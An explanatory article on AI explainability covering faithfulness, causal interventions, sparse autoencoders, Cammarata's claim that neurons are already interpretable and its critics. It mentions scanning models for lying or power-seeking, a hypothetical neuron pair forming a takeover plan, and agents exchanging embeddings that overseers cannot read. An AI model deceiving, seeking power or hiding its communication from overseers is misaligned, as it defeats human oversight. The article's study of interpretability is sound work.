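# Whether AI models are becoming more explainable, and how far their explanations can be trusted

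## What it means to explain a model's output

Explainability is the extent to which people can say why a model produced a particular output. The question first arose with systems that make predictions, such as those that score loan applicants or estimate whether a released prisoner will offend again. It now arises mostly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers disagree about whether these models are becoming easier to explain, partly because they disagree about what "explainable" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers used "interpretability" for several distinct ideas, often undefined. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin,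 2018) treats them almost as opposites. In that paper, an interpretable model is one that people can understand directly, while "explainable" usually means an opaque model with a second model added to explain it.

### How a language model learns and writes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. In a language model, "neuron" usually means a unit in a feed-forward layer. These layers alternate with attention layers, which bring in information from elsewhere in the text.

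Developers use an algorithm to set a network's weights instead of choosing them by hand. The network estimates the next word in a passage, and the algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real next word more probable. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, attribute what these models know about language and the world to this one exercise, repeated over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and code, for correct answers. Training almost entirely targets the network's output and leaves the algorithm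 to determine the internal steps that produce it.

A trained model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with a long list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn transforms these lists, mixing in context from the other tokens. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks one token.

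*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through the last step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.22. Dividing by that total gives the probabilities:

p(cat) = 7.39 / 11.22 = 0.659, p(ball) = 0.242, p(car) = 0.099

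The model draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next word. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the exponential step. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at 2 it falls to about 0.50. (The paper prints 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from its own formula.) Low temperatures are useful because, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, a vocabulary holds so many improbable tokens that plain random drawing picks one often enough to make the text incoherent.

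The model wrote "cat" partly by chance, because the word was drawn at random. The weights and the prompt determined the probability of each word in that draw, 0.659 for "cat" and only 0.099 for "car", and explanations are meant to account for these probabilities.

### Why access to every weight is not an explanation

Anyone who holds the weights can replay this computation and print every activation, but the result is a very long list of multiplications and additions. A programmer writes each line of ordinary software for a purpose and probably names the variables, whereas a model's weights have no names and nobody chose their values for a reason they could state. Anthropic, which develops Claude, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model performs billions of computations for every word, and that the strategies it learns in training "arrive inscrutable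 to us, the model's developers".

Thomas Fel, who works on vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, calls the model a glass box rather than the usual "black box". "We can see it," he says in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, "we just don't know what it means yet."

Under Lipton's strictest definition, a model is transparent if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A looser definition requires each part to have an intuitive meaning, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A large language model is too large to meet the strict definition. It also fails the looser one, at least at the level of single weights, because a value of 0.013 on the connection between two neurons means nothing until someone has worked out what those neurons respond to. Lipton adds that a decision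 tree with enough branches can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle to explaining a model's output. Rudin uses "black box" both for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. Many commercial language models are black boxes in both senses. Publishing their weights would end the secrecy, but the models would still be too complicated to comprehend.

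### Four meanings of "explainable"

People who ask for explainable AI may want disclosure, which means that the developer publishes how it built the model, including the data, training, tests and safeguards it used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little of this for most advanced models, though it acknowledges that companies sometimes need to protect trade secrets. Disclosure lets outsiders check many things, such as whether a bank trained its model on biased lending records, but it does not explain why a model gave a particular answer. Anthropic already had all the information it could disclose about its own model, and it still called the model's strategies inscrutable.

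Others want an explanation that makes sense to them. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. An explanation can be plausible even if it was produced without examining the model's computation. Their example is a separate text generator that has learned from explanations written by people and so produces what people would say. Lipton notes that humans also give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they decided. College admissions officers, for example, have credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality" where journalists and social scientists found underlying racial or gender discrimination.

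Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A faithful explanation may also sound absurd. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. "Asthma lowered the predicted risk" is therefore a faithful explanation of the model's output, even though it would be a poor guide to medical care.

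Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so on some inputs it will differ from the model. Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong", because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", and would rather have researchers establish for which tasks, or which regions of the input, an explanation is faithful enough to use. The word also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns, researchers who study false statements by models also use "faithfulness" for how closely a text sticks to the user's input. A model's summary can be faithful to an article in that sense even when the model's account of how it wrote the summary is false.

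The remaining demand is that an explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In their test, an observer sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses what the model will answer when some details of the question change. The observer guesses once without the explanation and once with it, and the gain in accuracy is the explanation's predictive value. Researchers usually call this simulatability, though Lipton uses the same word for something different, his strict standard of transparency.

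Researchers disagree about whether prediction is a measure of faithfulness or an alternative to it. Mayne and colleagues treat it as a measure. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes it as a move away from internal faithfulness towards usefulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats utility, or how well an explanation helps users reach their goals, as a separate quality. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical case in which explanations are useful but not at all faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

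### Where explanations come from

Some methods explain a model's output by probing the model from outside. Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, while other methods fit a simpler model that imitates the original. Both produce post-hoc explanations, which are made after the output and play no part in computing it.

A person can also ask the model why it answered as it did. The reply is a post-hoc explanation too, and the model generates it token by token, like any other text. This process does not guarantee that the reply draws on whatever produced the earlier answer. A chain of thought, the working that many current models write before they answer, is a little different because the model takes that text as input when it writes the rest.

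Other researchers study what happens inside the model. They record activations, look for patterns that represent something a person can name, and try to connect those patterns into identifiable steps of computation, called circuits. Anthropic justifies this approach by analogy with neuroscience, arguing that people do not know the details of how their own brains work, so asking them has limits and researchers have to look inside. Lipton made the same comparison in 2016, noting that humans may use one process to make decisions and another to explain them.

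### Correlation and intervention

An explanation of a model's output usually claims that a particular word, reason or activation caused it, but the most readily available evidence is correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a layer whose activations reliably predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may have detected some other property of the request that separately affects both this layer and the refusal. Such a common cause is called a confounder. Both possibilities predict the same observations, so collecting more observations won't show which is correct. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes between information that researchers can read from a network's activations and information that the network uses.

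Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by intervening, which means changing one part of the input or the network, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues write the result as p(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)), the probability of refusal when a researcher sets the layer to a chosen value *h̃*. If overwriting the layer changes the refusal rate, the layer influences refusal, at least under the conditions of the test. It may not be the only influence, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of request. The idea has a long history in philosophy, where manipulability theories, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* (2001), treat a cause as something that can be manipulated to change its effect.

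Joshi and colleagues arrange the possible questions on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung asks whether A correlates with B, the second whether changing A changes B, and the third whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence that answers the question on one rung is not enough to answer the question on the next.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if their scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes, and if training prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second condition matters because if a researcher deletes half the words of a sentence and the model was never trained on such fragments, the output may change because the text is an unfamiliar kind of input, regardless of what the deleted words contributed.

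### A loan model that uses only the postcode

Suppose a bank's model approves every applicant from a favoured postcode and refuses everyone else. Applicants also state their income, but the model ignores it. Houses in the favoured postcodes are expensive, so 95 out of 100 applicants have either both a high income and a favoured postcode or neither. An analyst who sees only the applications and the decisions proposes the explanation that the model approves people with high incomes.

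| Applicants | Income | Postcode | Model's decision | Decision the explanation predicts | Decision after changing income only | Decision after changing postcode only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | high | favoured | approve | approve | approve | refuse |
| 45 | low | other | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 3 | high | other | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| 2 | low | favoured | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |

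The explanation matches the model on 95 applicants and fails on the 5 for whom income and postcode would lead to different decisions. It is plausible, since banks are supposed to consider income, and an analyst who tested it only on the first 95 would never find anything wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it.

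Changing the inputs shows whether the explanation is correct, even for the applicants whose decisions it seems to fit perfectly. Resubmitting each form with only the stated income changed alters none of the 100 decisions, while changing only the postcode alters all 100. The other inputs must be held fixed because an applicant who got a large pay rise might move to a favoured district and then get the loan because of the new postcode.

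How much harm the false explanation does depends on who relies on it. The bank's planners could use the income rule to forecast next month's approvals in the same town and be roughly right. In a town where income and postcode are unrelated and half the applicants have high incomes, the rule would match the model only about half the time. A refused applicant who followed the rule and earned more would not improve their chances of approval.

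Rudin makes a similar argument about models that predict reoffending. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. In the data she has worked with, however, both factors correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A judge or defendant who took that rule as the reason for a prediction would be wrong about how the original model made it. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

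## The view that models are becoming readable

Rudin warned about second models that imitate the first from outside. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to describe the network's own computation. The optimists among them expect these descriptions to soon be good enough for developers to find a model's faults by examining its insides.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he wanted "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI. A developer would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, and for weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. It would then train the model further to correct what it found, and scan again to check whether the training had worked. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's personal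 bet was that a scan that worked reliably on even very advanced models would take 5 to 10 years. He feared this would be too slow, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist by 2026 or 2027.

Some results supported his optimism. In one exercise, a team deliberately gave a model a fault and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But much of his optimism came from a method for dealing with neurons that seemed to make no sense.

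### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Early interpretability researchers worked on vision models and found some neurons that were easy to understand. One detected cars, partly by responding to active wheel detectors in the area below. When Amodei and his colleagues turned to language models, they found a few neurons like this, but the vast majority were polysemantic, meaning they responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the standard example, a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

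The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent a concept as a pattern across several neurons, and that these patterns overlap. A network with 1,000 neurons that used each one for a single concept could represent only 1,000 concepts, which is far too few.

An example with two neurons shows how this could work. If one neuron's activation is plotted on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, each pair of activations is a point. Five concepts can each have a direction on this plot, spaced 72 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the point lies one unit from the origin in that concept's direction. A later neuron can detect a concept by measuring how far the point lies along that concept's direction. The result is 1 for the concept that is present, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two, so a later neuron that responds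 only to values above 0.5 will detect the right concept. The two original neurons are both polysemantic, because each responds to at least four of the five concepts.

The scheme fails when two concepts that are not neighbours occur together. Each of them then measures only 0.19, while the absent concept between them measures 0.62, so the later neurons would miss both and detect the absent one. Superposition is therefore only useful for concepts that rarely occur together, and on this account a neuron's concepts don't need to have anything else in common.

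A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate concepts. It takes the activations *x* from one layer, turns them into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *W*_enc, *W*_dec, *b* and *c* are numbers that training adjusts, and each column of *W*_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the original version, training minimises

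‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of all active features, and λ sets its weight. Developers keep the length of each direction fixed because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the directions longer.

In the star example, the concept at 72 degrees produces activations of 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron could rebuild these activations exactly, using strengths of 0.31 and 0.95, at a penalty of 1.26λ. A single feature pointing in the concept's direction also rebuilds them exactly, with a strength of 1 and a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. With a large enough set of activations, training should find all five directions without anyone specifying what the concepts are.

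In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, found over 30 million features, and used an AI system to help label them. Researchers could also amplify a feature. When they did this with the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million a small fraction.

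The enthusiasm did not last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features, and many features were vaguer than their labels. For example, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text. Another inherent drawback of the method is that researchers study an approximation of the network. They could skip that step if individual neurons were understandable after all.

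### The cat-and-car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay making this claim, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped create the view he was arguing against. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and in 2023 he started an OpenAI project to label neurons automatically, which had poor results.

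Goodfire has a commercial interest in models turning out to be readable. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes earlier work that relied on sparse autoencoders, so the claim is not simply an advertisement for what the company was already doing. Anthropic has a similar interest. Amodei wrote that it would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay a premium for explained decisions.

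The essay's best-known passage is about the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata looked again at a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common. He concluded that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron." A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's answer at length in *I Can See Everything*.

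The V-shape explanation is more convincing because it predicts the neuron's response to other images. Without those predictions, it could easily be an explanation that merely sounds good, since any two images have something in common. IBTimes UK reports that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push it the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The old description, "cats and cars", predicts none of this, but it was not exactly false. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

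Cammarata also withdraws the main example of superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network had stored the car feature in a combination of those neurons for later neurons to recover. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found no later neuron that used the combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

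His alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. In another case, quoted by Mowshowitz, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses contained "pr" words when decoded, and the Bengali had a similar connection when translated.

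Superposition and recursive generalization lead to different predictions about small networks. If networks pack unrelated concepts together because they run out of neurons, smaller ones should contain more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller versions were still understandable but covered broader categories, with one neuron responding to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. He attributes the original model's messy final layer to its architecture. Architectural improvements that other researchers had made for unrelated reasons raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer from almost none to 99–100%, without changing the model's size or training data.

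This is probably the best evidence in the essay, because it comes from changing the network and observing the result. It still depends on Cammarata's judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. InceptionV1 is also an image classifier from 2014, and a language model has to handle many more concepts.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

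A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In older language models such as GPT-2, an activation is either positive or close to zero. In most current ones, each neuron multiplies two numbers, a gate *g* and a second value *u*:

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

If *g* is 2, SiLU(*g*) is 1.76, so the activation is 5.28 when *u* is 3 and −5.28 when *u* is −3. The two activations push the layer's output in opposite directions and may occur on completely different texts, so it makes sense to study them separately. Doing so also makes the headline figure look better, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side.

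Many reports compared the 90% with a 2023 figure of 1.7%, the share of neurons that Cammarata's OpenAI project interpreted by its most generous measure. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project examined GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and counted whole neurons. It also used a different test, in which one language model described each neuron, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations, and the researchers scored how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. A neuron can have one main function and still fail this test if its description is too vague to predict when or how strongly it will activate.

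A fairer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata has re-examined it with modern AI tools, and according to Hindustan Times he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so most of the increase remains when the model is the same. It is unclear from the 70% figure how much of the increase comes from better tools and how much from a more lenient standard.

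Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, IBTimes UK reports. One neuron responds to both "do it yourself" and the letters "iy", which share a single meaning only to somebody who knows how the neuron developed.

Cammarata largely accepts that the number depends on the standard. In a note to the essay, he explains that it changes with how weak an activation the auditor considers and with what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He includes a rough figure because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he cares more about why things share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, researchers can study neurons directly, whether they count one meaning or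 three.

That is a reasonable answer to Nanda as far as the research goes, but it means the 90% doesn't deserve much weight. It matters more whether a description of a neuron lets someone predict what the neuron will do.

### Three tests of the claim

In an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata would probably agree with the first point, since he describes the essay as informal and "a working hypothesis". A fuller reply came on 10 November, when Goodfire released a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata.

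It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are divided into groups called experts and a router sends each token to only a few experts. Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Because this is an intervention of the kind described earlier, it shows that the model can predict nearly as well without those activations. A neuron has most of its effect when its activation is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports the optimistic view, because extreme activations are also the easiest to describe.

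To find out what each neuron does, they then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it seem similar to a human reader. They sorted these connections into groups, or modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the rest. One example is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. This partly answers Nanda, because it gives a criterion for "one job" that doesn't depend on whether someone can think of a phrase that covers every example. The researchers admit that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

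The last test is the closest to what the 2023 project tried to do. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them in ordinary language, and Tigges and colleagues checked the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair, in passages where the neuron was strongly active.
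- Agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a description that said only "western American states" would do nearly as well. Distinguishing passages about Colorado from passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% is better evidence because the simulated activations have to work inside the network. But it applies only to strong activations, and the damage that remains may be what someone investigating an unusual failure needs to know about.

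### More neurons in bigger models

All the sparsity figures in the companion paper come from one model. On 28 November, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which tests 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group let loss rise by at most the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token.

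Part of the result supports Goodfire. In all four families of dense models (ones without separate experts), the share of neurons needed falls as models get larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family it drops from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises steeply:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
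|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of this increase may come from the method. Larger models start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute amount, which makes the test somewhat stricter for them. But this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference.

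The companion paper's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its test left untouched one expert that every token passes through. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

They raise a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models in general. Neurons in these models look unusually selective, but only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. The same may not hold for the model that Goodfire used, where the router depends much less on what the token is, and they have not yet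 run this check on it. They plan to test next whether 90% of poles have one main job, as claimed.

Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token of an answer, even if each has a perfect label. Cammarata responds to this problem in the passages of his essay that Mowshowitz quotes. He concedes that modern networks are enormous, but says that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and that understanding one neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also expects AI agents to do most of the work. The disagreement is partly about who has to understand the model. If an agent's summary is enough, the growing number of neurons mainly adds to the cost of running the agents. If people need to follow the computation themselves, the number of neurons is a serious obstacle, and the agent's summary is another explanation that someone has to check.

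### From neurons to circuits

Labelling every neuron would still not explain an answer, because researchers also need to know which neurons combine to produce it. The best evidence that neurons are suitable for this comes from outside Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed conference paper from Stanford University and Transluce, another interpretability organisation. It compares circuits built from neurons with circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

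Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the difference between the two scores, *m*, measures how strongly it does so. To test a proposed circuit *C*, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation and measure *m* again:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. If the whole model favours "are" by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit alone by 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also set only the circuit to its average, which should remove the preference for "are". This kind of faithfulness covers one behaviour on one set of sentences, so it is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

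About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which is as good as circuits made of autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues found two reasons. Those comparisons had used the layer's output, which is what comes out after another set of weights has mixed the neurons' activations together. Measuring the activations before the mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap came from the way researchers choose which neurons to include. Removing every neuron in turn would take too long, so they estimate each one's effect from the change in its activation between two versions of a sentence, such as "The parents" and "The parent":

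estimated effect of neuron v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

The last factor is the rate at which *m* changes with the activation. Arora and colleagues calculated it in a simplified copy of the model, which gives cleaner estimates, and then tested the resulting circuits on the original.

Their other main example repeats a study that Anthropic had done with learned features. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method picked out 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead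 of the city. The group for the general idea of a state had no such effect on the model's top answer.

That example is persuasive about the 23 neurons, but it doesn't cover the 234 others that also had high scores. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem. For subject-verb agreement, one of the simplest things a language model does, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

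Neurons may not capture everything, either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its activations. Many of their features were "neurons in disguise", which supports Cammarata. The remaining features varied between training runs, which makes them look less like real parts of the network. But they represented many interpretable concepts that did not correspond to single neurons.

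Nanda's larger objection is about such combinations. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but never be able to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for both neurons would not reveal what the pair does, which leaves a real gap in the evidence. He calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

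Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, was harsher. According to *Media Monitor*, he wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a model someone understands, so his figure is no firmer than Cammarata's 90%. The two figures are also compatible, because someone could correctly name the main job of nine poles in ten and still explain almost nothing the model does, just as someone who knows most of the words in a foreign dictionary may not be able to follow a conversation.

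Cammarata replies that understanding some parts of a network makes others easier to understand. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one concept such as deception, because deceptive behaviour is probably made up of many smaller parts that researchers will only recognise once they know what surrounds them. In the essay he raises the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls it "highly speculative". He told MIT Technology Review that his news was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

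## The view that understanding is falling behind

Cammarata's critics mostly argued about how well researchers understand today's models. Other sceptics are more concerned about the future. One of their claims is that understanding grows more slowly than capability, so people understand each generation of models less well than the last. Another is that complete understanding of a large model is impossible in principle, or would be useless in practice. Better tools or slower development could close the gap if only the first claim is true, but neither would help if the second is true.

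### Three trends that could widen the gap

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, made the first claim in a June 2026 editorial in *Science*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to understand AI well enough to oversee it meaningfully, though not down to every parameter, and they consider even partial understanding useful when it catches risks early. Horvitz (2024) had already raised this worry in *A Moment in Time for AI*, which described capabilities as "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". The editorial also describes three trends that could make the problem worse.

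One reason for this view is that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems. Horvitz and West call the result operational opacity, meaning that people can see the outcomes but find it harder to explain what produced them. Suppose an agent tries 500 variations on a training recipe and keeps the one that scores best. The developers have a log of every change and score, but perhaps nobody knows why that variation did best. People then also lose track of the process around the model, which they used to understand better. The finished model isn't necessarily harder to interpret, because nobody chose the weights of earlier models either.

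Horvitz and West suggest that systems that contribute to their own development should also produce explanations for people to examine. Someone would have to check those explanations, like any others. Automation can also help understanding. For example, Goodfire used AI agents to describe neurons.

Agents also communicate more with each other, and their messages could drift away from language that people can follow. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity. Amazon Science's *Scientific frontiers of agentic AI* argues that agents have no reason to use human languages among themselves, because their inherent language is embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text and images inside a model. Writing a word reduces such a list to a single token, so two agents that exchanged the lists directly could pass on more information, but a person watching would see only numbers. This is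 a forecast based on what would be efficient, and it doesn't show that agents have begun to do it. Groups of agents did surprise their developers in 2026, but that doesn't show it either, since agents can surprise people while writing in plain English. A later section covers the related question of whether a single model's chain of thought stays readable, on which there is more evidence.

The remaining trend is that models may come to understand people better than people understand models. Agents that help someone with everyday tasks for months could build a detailed picture of that person, including "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging". TechRadar's opening summary says that AI systems can already model these drivers, but the body of the article says only that long-running agents may do so. In one possible test, which TechRadar does not mention, an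 agent would guess 100 of a user's choices and the user would guess 100 of the agent's. Repeating the test a year later would show which of them had improved.

The editorial gives no measurements for any of the three trends. AI-assisted development is already happening, but its effect on human understanding is still a forecast. The editorial's subtler worry, that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", is also a forecast, and better interpretability tools would not prevent that loss of interest.

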